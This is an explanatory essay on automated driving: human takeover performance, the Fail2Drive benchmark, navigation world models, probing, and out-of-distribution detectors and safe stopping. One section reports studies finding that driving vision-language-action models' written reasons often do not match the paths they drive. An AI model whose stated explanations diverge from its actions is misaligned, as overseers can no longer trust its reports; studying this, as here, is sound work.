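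A driver who has not braked on snow since last year will brake too late in the first snow of winter, out of habits formed on dry roads. A car may need 48 metres to brake from 50 km/h on packed snow, compared with 14 metres on a dry road. Drivers can see snow, but black ice can look like a wet road. Black ice is therefore a concept shift, because the road looks familiar but the right speed has changed.

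Floodwater is the most awkward case for Cummings's argument, because top-down reasoning is only as reliable as the expectation behind it. A driver who knows the road infers that it continues under the water much as it did the day before. Drivers use the same kind of inference to find a lane marking under snow, but in a flood it can be fatal, because the water may be deeper than it looks or may have washed the road away.

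The drivers who know a route best may be the most at risk at roadworks. A commuter who has driven the same stretch at 110 km/h every morning for a year does not expect a stationary queue round the bend.

Crash records include the drivers who crashed in fog but not those who got through, so they don't show how well people drive in such conditions. A failure rate would require an estimate of both groups. The cases do show that if people have a general grasp of driving, it doesn't rule out serious and predictable mistakes. Requiring a machine to be free of such mistakes before crediting it with any general skill would set a standard that people do not meet.

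A thousand human drivers who meet an odd arrangement of cones will respond in many ways, and most will probably get through. Cars running the same software will tend to respond alike, so they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Losing awareness while the system drives

A driver who only monitors has less to do and so less reason to look. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", which Hollnagel and Dekker restate. The human contribution becomes more crucial as the automation becomes more advanced. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. They also install the automation because it is more reliable than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working.

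On a motorway, the system drives in easy conditions and leaves roadworks, fog and snow to the driver. People drive badly in those conditions even when they have been driving all along. While the system is driving, boredom and the passive role lead people to take up other tasks. According to a review cited by Pandey, this happens on real roads as well as in simulators.

Level 3 motorway systems, including Drive Pilot, have typically given the driver ten seconds to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond to a takeover request before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, except in a severe failure.

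Taking hold of the wheel generally takes only a few seconds. Understanding the scene takes longer, because the driver has to work through all three of Endsley's levels of situational awareness from the beginning. The driver can find a lorry in the next lane at a glance, but has to watch it for a while to judge how fast the gap is closing, and has to check the mirrors as well. Takeover is usually measured by a hand or foot movement, so a driver can count as having taken over before knowing why the car issued the takeover request.

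In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Pandey describes, drivers took longer to respond to a request to take over when there were other vehicles around, and then handled the car less well. Talking had no effect on how long they took. In another study Pandey cites, requests that combined sound, image and vibration worked best, and those that used only an image worked worst. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss an image.

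Keeping the driver steering alongside the system gives partial protection when the system fails. Pandey reports an experiment by Mulder and Abbink on shared control, in which driver and system steer together and the driver feels the system's force through the wheel. With 1.4 seconds to contact, the hit rate was 21.2 percent when people steered alone and 15.2 percent with shared control. When the shared control malfunctioned, the rate rose to 64.7 percent, compared with 100 percent under full automation. Drivers who were already steering could sometimes overrule the fault, but their hit rate was still about three times that of drivers steering alone.

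### Failures that the system does not announce

A system can request a takeover only if it has detected a problem. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied what happens at Level 2 when the system misses the problem. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers each supervised a drive with six failures. In each failure, the car headed toward a hazard it had missed, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle or the start of a construction zone, and no alarm sounded. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds.

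The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 failures counted, or about one in seven. The average "lead time" at takeover was 1.1 seconds, which appears to mean the time left before the collision. A car at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in that time, barely enough distance to stop on a dry road.

These drivers had advantages that ordinary drivers lack. They were between 23 and 42 years old, knew driver assistance systems and had practised on a similar failure just beforehand. The scoring was also generous, because drivers only had to press the brake or turn the wheel far enough in time. The simulator then skipped ahead as if the car had avoided the hazard, so some of the 186 successes might have been crashes on a real road. The drivers also met six failures in one drive, far more than anyone should meet in normal use, and real drivers who go months without one may be less alert.

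In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a takeover at night were about one-fifteenth of those by day, with a plausible range of one-sixth to one-fortieth. On the central estimate, a driver with a 95 percent chance of taking over when the system failed by day would have a 56 percent chance at night. Lead time was 0.6 seconds shorter at night, and 1.1 seconds shorter for hazards that were hidden at first.

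Wang and colleagues also tested displays projected onto the view ahead. One drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another drew the car's planned path, and a third combined the two. The boxes alone raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points, where the average rating was 5.2. Adding the planned path lowered awareness by 0.45 points compared with the boxes alone. The combined display still raised trust the most, by 21 points over no display (ratings ranged from 0 to 91), but more trust is a doubtful benefit when the car is about to hit someone.

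None of the displays had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over, although with 48 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers suggest that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, since drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew whether they had braked for a pedestrian, and those who had braked in time had good reason to report that they had been aware. Flach warned about this circularity. Asking the questions during a freeze, before the hazard appeared, would have avoided it.

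## Tests of whether driving models grasp the traffic situation

A model that understands a traffic scene should respond to anything that affects its path, even if it looks unfamiliar, and drive on when a familiar object does not affect its path. A fair test needs both situations, because a model that brakes for anything odd would pass if researchers only replaced traffic cones with unfamiliar objects, and one that ignores cones would pass if they only put cones on the grass beside the road.

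The test also has to measure how the model drives. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that benchmarks that ask a model about hazards or right of way typically check whether its answers are correct, not whether it then brakes or yields more safely. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat awareness as a functional capacity that researchers can measure without settling whether a machine is conscious. They cite other researchers' warning that apparent self-awareness in a language model may be sophisticated pattern recognition. Changing the scene helps to distinguish awareness from pattern recognition, because a learned pattern should fail once its cue is gone.

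### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a test of this kind built in CARLA, a driving simulator that many academic groups use. It has 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. The two routes in a pair share the same stretch of road and the same traffic. One is an ordinary road or a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has an addition or change not found in standard CARLA. The changed scenarios fall into 17 classes, and the rules forbid training on them.

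All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8 percent relative to the unchanged routes, or about 15 percentage points. The researchers combine the success rate *S* with a driving score *D*, which rewards progress and deducts points for infractions, by taking the harmonic mean:

H = 2DS / (D + S)

TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1 percent on the changed routes. Its combined score of 67.5 was the highest of the seven models. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, had the highest score on the unchanged routes, 86.4, but fell to 64.8 on the changed ones.

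The 17 classes fall into four categories. The last column of the table gives the average change in the combined score for the four models that did well on the unchanged routes: PlanT 2.0, TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD.

| Category | Example of a change | Correct response | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Construction site beside the road | Drive on normally | −4.4% |
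| New appearance, braking | Animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| New appearance, steering | Unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | Go around it | −33.6% |
| New behaviour | Obstacle across the whole road | Stop and wait | −53.6% |

Performance fell most when the situation required new behaviour, because the models had no suitable action to copy. In training, they had seen only obstacles that a car could pass. When the road is fully blocked, the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle, but the models mostly kept following their lane. Animals crossing the road were also new to the models, but required only braking, which they had done many times for pedestrians.

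The 53.6 percent figure also reflects a difference in difficulty between the routes. In three of the four classes that require new behaviour, the matching route has no obstacle, so even a model trained on other blocked roads might score lower on the harder route. The comparison for animals is fairer, because a pedestrian crosses the road on the matching route and the car has to brake on both.

The models' braking carried over fairly well to unfamiliar situations. Three of the four models stopped as reliably at partly covered stop signs as at clean ones. The fourth, SimLingo, had its stopping infractions rise from 6 to 33 percent, but it still detected the signs and lost points for stopping too far before the line. The models were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs or crocodiles. They seem to have a partly general braking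 skill, limited by how closely a new object resembles a person.

The results at construction sites look more like the product of shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard sites and zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign, which was still an obstruction. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to zero when the sign was removed. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might.

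SimLingo, which is built on a model pretrained on images and language, matched TransFuser++ on the unchanged routes but scored about five points lower on the changed ones. Pretraining had helped more in the VISTA simulations, where the task of following the road stayed the same. Pretraining alone was not enough to produce the new behavior that CARLA's blocked roads required.

### Perception, comprehension and projection in three crashes

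Endsley's three levels help locate these failures, but they do not correspond to separate parts of a driving system. Ullrich and colleagues note that situational awareness spans several modules, from perception well into planning. A crash at one of these obstacles can therefore have several explanations.

At one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle. Perception had worked, at least in the part of the network that outputs detected objects, and projection was easy because the vehicle was stationary. The model most likely failed at comprehension, in that it did not treat a vehicle blocking the road as a reason to stop.

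TransFuser++ produces its object detections as an auxiliary task, in parallel with its driving plan. A correct box around the vehicle therefore shows that the network contained the information, but not that the plan used it. A person who saw the lorry and drove into it would seem to have misjudged the situation, but the network's detection of the lorry may have had little influence on its steering.

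PlanT 2.0 is a better test of comprehension because it does not have to perceive anything. The simulator gives it the position of each object, and at fully blocked roads it had to work out from the objects' positions and sizes that they left no gap. Its combined score there fell by 69.5 percent, the largest drop of the four models, while TransFuser++ lost 26.7 percent. This is the clearest failure of comprehension among the three crashes. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, meaning that PlanT 2.0 had learned the exact sizes and places of obstacles in its training data.

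The third obstacle was a wall across the road, with a full-size picture of a road on it in four out of five cases. Each of the four models' combined score fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo failed to perceive the wall in one run, planning a path along the pictured road and identifying a car in the picture. In another run, it perceived the wall but misunderstood its extent, and tried to change lanes although the wall blocked the whole road.

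The picture of a road printed on the wall explains the other crashes less easily. TransFuser++ did not react, although its lidar should detect a wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, so if the wall was among the objects it was given, it probably failed in the same way as at the other blocked roads. The picture might also briefly deceive a human driver, so a crash into hay bales is better evidence of poor comprehension than a crash into the printed wall.

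None of these cases tests projection alone. The closest involves a group of pedestrians walking along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo slowed down but often drove too close and hit them when they paused, colliding in 87 percent of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there. The model seems to have treated the pedestrians as a vehicle to follow, so misidentifying them may have led it to mispredict what they would do next.

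### A taxi model and its map of Manhattan

Crashes alone don't show what a model has learned internally. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this more closely in a simpler navigation task. They trained language models on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models learned to predict the next direction without being given a map.

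The models did well by the usual measure. Nearly 100 percent of their predicted turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 percent of new trips. But legal moves can be so easy to predict that a high score reveals little about what a model understands. For example, in a simplified version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a player who picks columns at random without seeing the board will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

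Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test. If the two routes end at different corners, the model should recognise continuations that are possible from only one corner. It found 20 percent of these.

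The researchers also trained a model on random walks through the city. It scored 0.50 when the corners were the same and had an almost perfect score when they were different. But the map they reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone could not explain the incoherent map.

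The researchers tested how the models handled detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1 percent chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 66 percent. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly a third of trips of that length would include a detour, so nearly every trip with a detour seems to have failed. At a 10 percent chance per turn, only 6 percent of its routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93 percent of the time when half its turns were subject to such changes.

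In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the random-walk model's internal activity, and their findings changed how the model was interpreted. They could identify the taxi's current corner from this activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of corners. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced the internal signal for one corner with that for another. In 93 percent of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the substituted corner. When they inserted signals for random corners, this happened in 8 percent.

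The model therefore had an accurate map and used it, but could fail to track the taxi's position. Its signal for the current corner became especially weak when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination, and signals for other corners could then interfere. These situations made up 0.1 percent of the training data and 5.4 percent of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. A similar failure in a car would look as if the model had not learned the road, when it had learned the road but applied that knowledge to the wrong place.

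The original conclusion still holds for models trained on efficient routes. In the shortest-route model, the same method could reliably identify the taxi's position for only 12.7 percent of corners. The random-walk model had more varied training data, but it also had more of it, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million. For a third model, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, the figure was still only 17.1 percent, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity. Recordings of careful human drivers resemble the efficient routes because they contain few wrong turns and recoveries.

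### Reading predictions inside driving models

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from a driving model's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* used probes to read models' predictions of where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later. The models had learned from recorded traffic or by trial and error in simulation, and the researchers varied the amount of training data.

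With more data, the models became better at disregarding vehicles that would stay far away, but they were less good at singling out the dangerous ones. Before collisions in simulation, the imitation model's signal for the vehicle it was about to hit stayed weak and became concentrated only in the last second, when a car at 50 km/h barely has room to stop. The model did eventually represent the right vehicle, so the failure is closer to predicting the danger late than to not perceiving the vehicle.

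The researchers also removed other vehicles from the scenes, which should have made driving easier, but the car left the road more often and made less progress. The models had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic to infer where the road went. This effect shrank as the training data grew, which fits the view that scale improves general skill, at least on this point. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) linked the internal concepts of end-to-end models to their predictions and also found that learned correlations, which need not be causal, often influenced those predictions.

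However, when researchers in the same probing study changed a model's internal prediction of another vehicle, the model's own planned path often changed too. In some tests they made the other vehicle appear to be on a collision course, and in others they corrected a mistaken prediction. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases (62 percent) across three models. In many of these cases, the model slowed down or chose another route to avoid the vehicle.

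The experiment shows that the models can use predictions about other road users, which a model that only matched scenes to steering commands might not do. But the researchers measured the plan with a second probe and did not let the car drive on after each change. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a real mistake. The results are good evidence that the predictions affect the plan, but much weaker evidence that better predictions would prevent collisions.

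### Stated reasons and actual paths

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a short account of the scene and produce a path. If a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, it appears to have identified a hazard and understood its importance. Some developers train models specifically to do this. The model in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), for example, learns to name a visible warning sign, infer a hazard that has not yet appeared and recommend a response.

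A driving model's explanation may be sensible but have little to do with the path it plans. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. One practical reason for this design is that writing out long explanations is too slow for real-time driving. TransFuser++ had a similar problem at the blocked road, where its detection was correct but its plan did not take that detection into account.

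Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models whose paths depend on the preceding reasoning. They edited each model's reasoning, kept the images the same and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude changes caused by wording alone. They also blanked out the cameras to get a reference for a large change in path.

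On one set of scenes, deleting the text for the model AutoVLA moved the path 0.45 metres more than paraphrasing it did. Negating the stated decision added less than 2 centimetres, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was the model most sensitive to meaning. Rewriting its decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

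A small response to edited text can be appropriate. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone edits the text to read that the road is clear, a safe model should rely on the cameras. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether the text explains the path, but it does not show that the model failed to understand the scene.

Manalu and colleagues then edited the images instead, removing the object that a model had named as important, such as a stopped lorry, and running the model again. In the scenes they tested, the new description no longer mentioned the missing object, so the models' descriptions depended on what the cameras showed. However, the path did not always match the new description. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurred overall.

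They also compared stated directions with actual paths in unedited scenes. AutoVLA ended up on the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Yet AutoVLA was the model whose path hardly changed when its decision was negated. Its text and path may agree because both follow the driving instruction it receives.

Curved roads may partly explain Alpamayo-1.5's poor result. Its text often describes a small nudge within the lane, while the test appears to measure the end of the path against the car's original heading. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that follows its lane for 100 metres ends up about 10 metres to one side, and a half-metre nudge the other way would still leave it on that side. But left and right bends should partly cancel out, and the median end points for "left" and "right" differed by only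 a centimetre, so curvature alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, found a similar disconnect when they compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes. One version had been trained further with rewards for better driving. Its paths often improved even in scenes where a human judge found that its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

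Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasons, decision and path consistent with one another. On artificial images of rare scenes, it was 1.6 times as responsive to relevant changes as a leading model. For example, a car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. This is some of the best evidence that reasons can contribute to driving in unfamiliar scenes. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not prove the reasons affect the driving, since a model could choose its path by other means and still give a matching account. The new training may also have improved the model's driving independently of the text.

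### Objections to the tests

One driver in the CARLA benchmark, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data, succeeded on 97.0 percent of the unchanged routes and 95.3 percent of the changed ones. This shows that the routes are solvable, but it is not evidence that written rules generalise better than learned models, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program to handle these scenarios. A fair comparison would use new scenarios that its programmers had not seen.

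The simulator is a more serious limitation. Gerstenecker and colleagues restrict their claims to simulation and argue that robustness there is necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness on the road. It may not even be necessary, because a model that depends on fine visual detail missing from CARLA could fail in simulation but be robust on the road. The paired design helps because both routes look equally artificial, so a model that has trouble only with simulated images should do badly on both.

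The benchmark's design cannot correct for what the models learned in CARLA. In CARLA's standard scenarios, pedestrians appear only when they matter, and only emergency vehicles take the right of way unlawfully. Shortcuts such as "react to every pedestrian" therefore worked throughout training. Real traffic includes crowds on pavements and ordinary drivers who ignore priority, so training on a commercial fleet's data would remove many of these shortcuts. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that narrow training produces shortcuts than that cars on the road use the same ones.

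Commercial models are also far larger than most of the models in these studies, and later academic models score higher on the CARLA benchmark. Waymo's scaling results give some reason to expect that larger models trained on more data would do better. But size alone does not reliably predict performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while making each layer wider barely helped. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a network of this deep, narrow design with 88 million parameters completed 77.5 percent of trips with detours, compared with 63.1 percent for the random-walk model with 1.5 billion parameters.

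## Detecting the edge of the domain and stopping safely

A driverless car can respond safely to a blocked road without working out how to get past, as long as it detects that it cannot continue as usual and then does something safer than continuing. Engineers build separate checks for the limits written in the specification and the limits of what a model has learned, because a car can cross either kind of limit without crossing the other.

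### Two checks with different blind spots

An ODD monitor checks whether current readings, such as rainfall, light and position on the map, satisfy the written specification of the operating domain. If they don't, or soon won't, the system requests a takeover or begins a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition.

The monitor has to check the road ahead as well as the car's current position. Shakeri treats every attribute as a function of time and place, and gives the example of a car that may drive only on motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. If there is a pedestrian zone ahead, the specification holds at the car's current position but not a little further on. A monitor that checked only the current position would not raise the alarm until the car had reached the pedestrian zone.

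An ODD monitor also depends on correct measurements. Hodge and colleagues mention software that assumes Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit. A car that read 30 degrees Fahrenheit as 30 degrees Celsius would rule out ice when the air was just below freezing.

An OOD detector compares the input with the training data rather than with a list. It scores how unfamiliar each image, or each object in an image, is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" for both checks, and distinguish inputs outside the operating domain from inputs outside what the model has captured.

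An ODD monitor and an OOD detector can each miss what the other would catch. When a lorry carries a load of traffic lights along a dry motorway, the road type, light, rain and speed all meet the specification, so the ODD monitor raises no alert, but an OOD detector may well flag traffic lights moving at 80 km/h. When a driverless taxi crosses a city boundary into an area where it has no permit, the OOD detector misses the change because the streets look like thousands in its training data, but a simple map check would catch it.

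Even together, the two checks may miss mistakes that a model makes on inputs its training data cover.

### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a perception network sorts objects into *K* classes, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. For each object it computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

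The simplest detector uses the largest of these, the **maximum softmax probability**. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. The score is

1 − max p_k

so an object that fits no class clearly gets a high score. With three classes and logits of 8, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 99.7 percent and the score is only 0.003.

But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An object with logits of 2, −4 and −5 also gets a probability of 99.7 percent, although the network has found much less support for every class. The **energy score**, which Liu and colleagues applied to this problem in 2020, keeps the information that softmax discards:

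E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy is about −8 for the first object and −2 for the second. Higher energy indicates a less familiar object, so a threshold of −5 would flag only the second. This works if the network has learned to produce larger logits for familiar objects, which ordinary training often achieves but doesn't guarantee.

The **Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's internal features, usually the list of numbers just before the logits. Engineers pass the training images through the network and record the average feature vector μ_k of each class, along with a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these averages. For a new image with features f(x), the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

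D(x) = min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, an image 4 units from the average on the first has a squared distance of 16, while an image 4 units from the average on the second has 0.64. The method's weakness is that its features come from a network trained to separate known classes. If that training left the features insensitive to whatever makes an object strange, the object will have ordinary features and a short distance.

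The last method trains several networks that differ in their random starting values and measures their **disagreement**. As the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed, such copies can be nearly identical on familiar images and diverge on changed ones. Let p⁽ᵐ⁾ be the probabilities from network *m*, let p̄ be the average over all *M* networks, and let H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k be the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The disagreement is

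I = H(p̄) − [H(p⁽¹⁾) + … + H(p⁽ᴹ⁾)] / M

Suppose several networks classify an upright shape as either a person or a post. If every network gives each answer 50 percent, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their individual entropies are both 0.69, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. This result suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, as a distant shape at dusk may be. If half the networks give "person" 100 percent and the other half give "post" 100 percent, the average prediction is still 50 percent for each, but every network's own entropy is zero and the disagreement is 0.69. In this case the training data did not settle the answer, which is a better sign than ambiguity that the object lies outside those data.

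An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one, and it fails when all its members have learned the same shortcut.

### How researchers grade a detector

Every score needs a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms on familiar ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

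The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that scores inputs at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Zech and colleagues also used AUROC to evaluate their pneumonia detector.

A car's detector runs at a single threshold, so researchers often also report the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. This is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Papers on image classifiers often reverse the roles, and their measure of the same name, usually written FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones.

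*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors that score every pixel in photographs of road scenes. One part of the benchmark contains strange objects, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the image. The other contains obstacles on the road ahead, and only pixels in the road area count. The table gives the approximate share of ordinary pixels that each method flags when it catches 95 percent of the strange ones.

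| Method | Strange objects anywhere | Obstacles on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72% | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 13% |
| Ensemble | 91% | 77% |

Flagging pixels at random would give 95 percent in both columns, so the ensemble was hardly better than chance on strange objects. The networks were trained on ordinary street scenes from a few cities, while the photographs came from many other places. Much of the background was therefore unfamiliar too, although the benchmark counts it as ordinary. Restricting the test to the road surface removes most of this background.

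Later detectors raised far fewer false alarms. In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) treated a pixel as unknown if it matched none of the known classes, and trained the network on street scenes with objects pasted in from other pictures. The false-alarm rates fell to about 5 percent for strange objects and 0.1 percent for obstacles. It is less clear how well this works for objects unlike the pasted ones. Even at 5 percent, a two-megapixel picture of an ordinary street would have about 100,000 wrongly flagged pixels, which the system would have to group into objects before deciding whether to brake.

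### One correct alarm in about 530

Good scores on a benchmark can still mean poor alarms on the road, because benchmarks contain many strange inputs and roads contain few. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is truly outside the training distribution, and a detector catches 95 percent of these frames with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In 10,000 frames it will raise, on average, 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

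(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

or about 1 in 530. At ten frames per second, 10,000 frames last 17 minutes, so the false alarms would come every two seconds.

With 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, this detector would have an excellent AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames followed normal curves of equal width. But the AUROC does not reflect how common unfamiliar frames are.

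Raising the threshold helps only to a limited extent. For half the alarms to be correct at 95 percent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. With the same normal curves, a threshold strict enough to reach that rate would catch only a third of the unfamiliar frames, and about three in four alarms would still be false.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. In a district where 1 frame in 100 is outside the training distribution, about one in six of the original detector's alarms is correct. Information about the surroundings can therefore make the same alarm more believable. For example, a system notified of roadworks has reason to respond to a score that it should ignore on an ordinary stretch of road.

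### Evidence gathered over time

A car sees the same scene many times as it approaches, so it can wait for several alarms before acting. Each alarm is 19 times as likely on an unfamiliar frame as on a familiar one (95 percent against 5 percent). If errors in successive frames were independent, the odds would be multiplied by 19 each time:

odds after *n* alarms in a row = 19ⁿ / 9,999

After three alarms, the chance that the scene really is unfamiliar would be 41 percent, and after five it would be 99.6 percent. Five frames take half a second, in which a car at 95 km/h travels 13 metres. Waiting for five alarms is a good tradeoff on an open road, but less so when a worker has stepped out 30 metres ahead.

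But errors in successive frames are correlated. Waiting removes false alarms from sensor noise or a brief reflection, which are gone a frame later, but not those from a wet patch or an odd advertisement that triggers the detector for as long as it is in view. Suppose such lasting causes account for a tenth of the false alarms, or 0.5 percent of all familiar frames. Even if every other false alarm disappears, only about 1 warning in 66 will be correct after five frames.

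Missed detections have the same problem. If a network's features don't capture what is strange about a plain cone, the score may stay low in every frame. Fifty low scores then provide little more evidence than one, but a system that treated them as independent would become increasingly confident that the scene was ordinary.

Evidence that changes as the car gets closer helps most. An object covers more pixels, and the camera sees it from a different angle. Lidar or radar may also respond to something that the camera cannot separate from the background. The car uses up some of its stopping distance while collecting this evidence, unless it slows down at the same time.

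### Unusual scenes that are safe and ordinary ones that are not

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how unlike the training data an input is. This score is useful only as far as it predicts mistakes, and a model can drive correctly past many things it has never seen. For example, a lorry carrying a full-size plastic cow might produce the highest score of the day, but the car only has to keep its usual distance. Braking hard would create a danger, especially for the driver behind.

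Conditions outside the domain are more dangerous when they look familiar, as when black ice passes for a wet road. At 90 km/h, the planner that Ceresini and colleagues tested needed more distance to stop than its overhead picture covered, yet an empty motorway would have looked normal in that picture. No measure of unfamiliarity could have revealed this, but comparing the stopping distance at that speed with the picture's range could have.

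Hodge and colleagues say a monitor should identify unsafe outputs, such as a dangerous plan, as well as strange inputs and uncertainty in the model. At the blocked road in CARLA, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle but planned to drive through it. A separate check that the planned path crosses no detected object would have caught the error without judging how unusual the scene was. This check could not have helped with an object that perception had missed.

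Engineers could also train a detector to predict the driving model's mistakes directly. It would learn from recorded mistakes, so it would be best at recognising those that engineers already know about. Hodge and colleagues ask for a plan for responding to an alert: an immediate action, an assessment of how serious it is, and steps to correct the cause.

### Slowing down, asking for help and stopping

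The immediate action can be mild when the evidence is weak. If 1 alarm in 530 is correct, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in the correct case is more than about 530 times the harm it causes in each false alarm. Easing off the accelerator may meet that condition, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway probably won't, because every false alarm would leave the car stationary in front of fast traffic.

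Slowing down also lets the car gather more information over the same distance. Going from 100 to 70 km/h halves the braking distance, and a camera that takes ten pictures per second then records one every 1.9 metres instead of every 2.8. If the scene becomes clear, the car can speed up again after losing a few seconds.

If the situation remains unclear, the car can request remote assistance. It might send its camera images with a proposed action, such as crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out, and wait for a person to confirm the action or choose another. The car still does the driving, so a delay in the connection doesn't affect its steering. Remote assistance requires a working connection and an available person. The car must also detect that it needs help, so it won't send a request when its model is confidently wrong.

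When help doesn't come or would come too late, a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International's definition allows the car to stop in its current path, move out of traffic first, or return to its depot. The choice depends on what has failed and where the car is. A car that has lost its cameras may only be able to brake in a straight line, while one that has only reached a confusing junction can usually find a place to park.

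"Minimal" is relative to the car's other options at that moment. A stationary car poses little danger in a quiet side street but more on an elevated road at night, though its software may record a successful stop in both places. On the elevated road, a lorry approaching at 80 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

Pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car must detect its surroundings, predict and plan well enough to change lanes, and a fault in those functions may be the reason it needs to stop. Designers can reserve a simpler, separate set of functions for pulling over, or have the car track the nearest safe stopping place throughout the trip so that it has a plan before anything fails.

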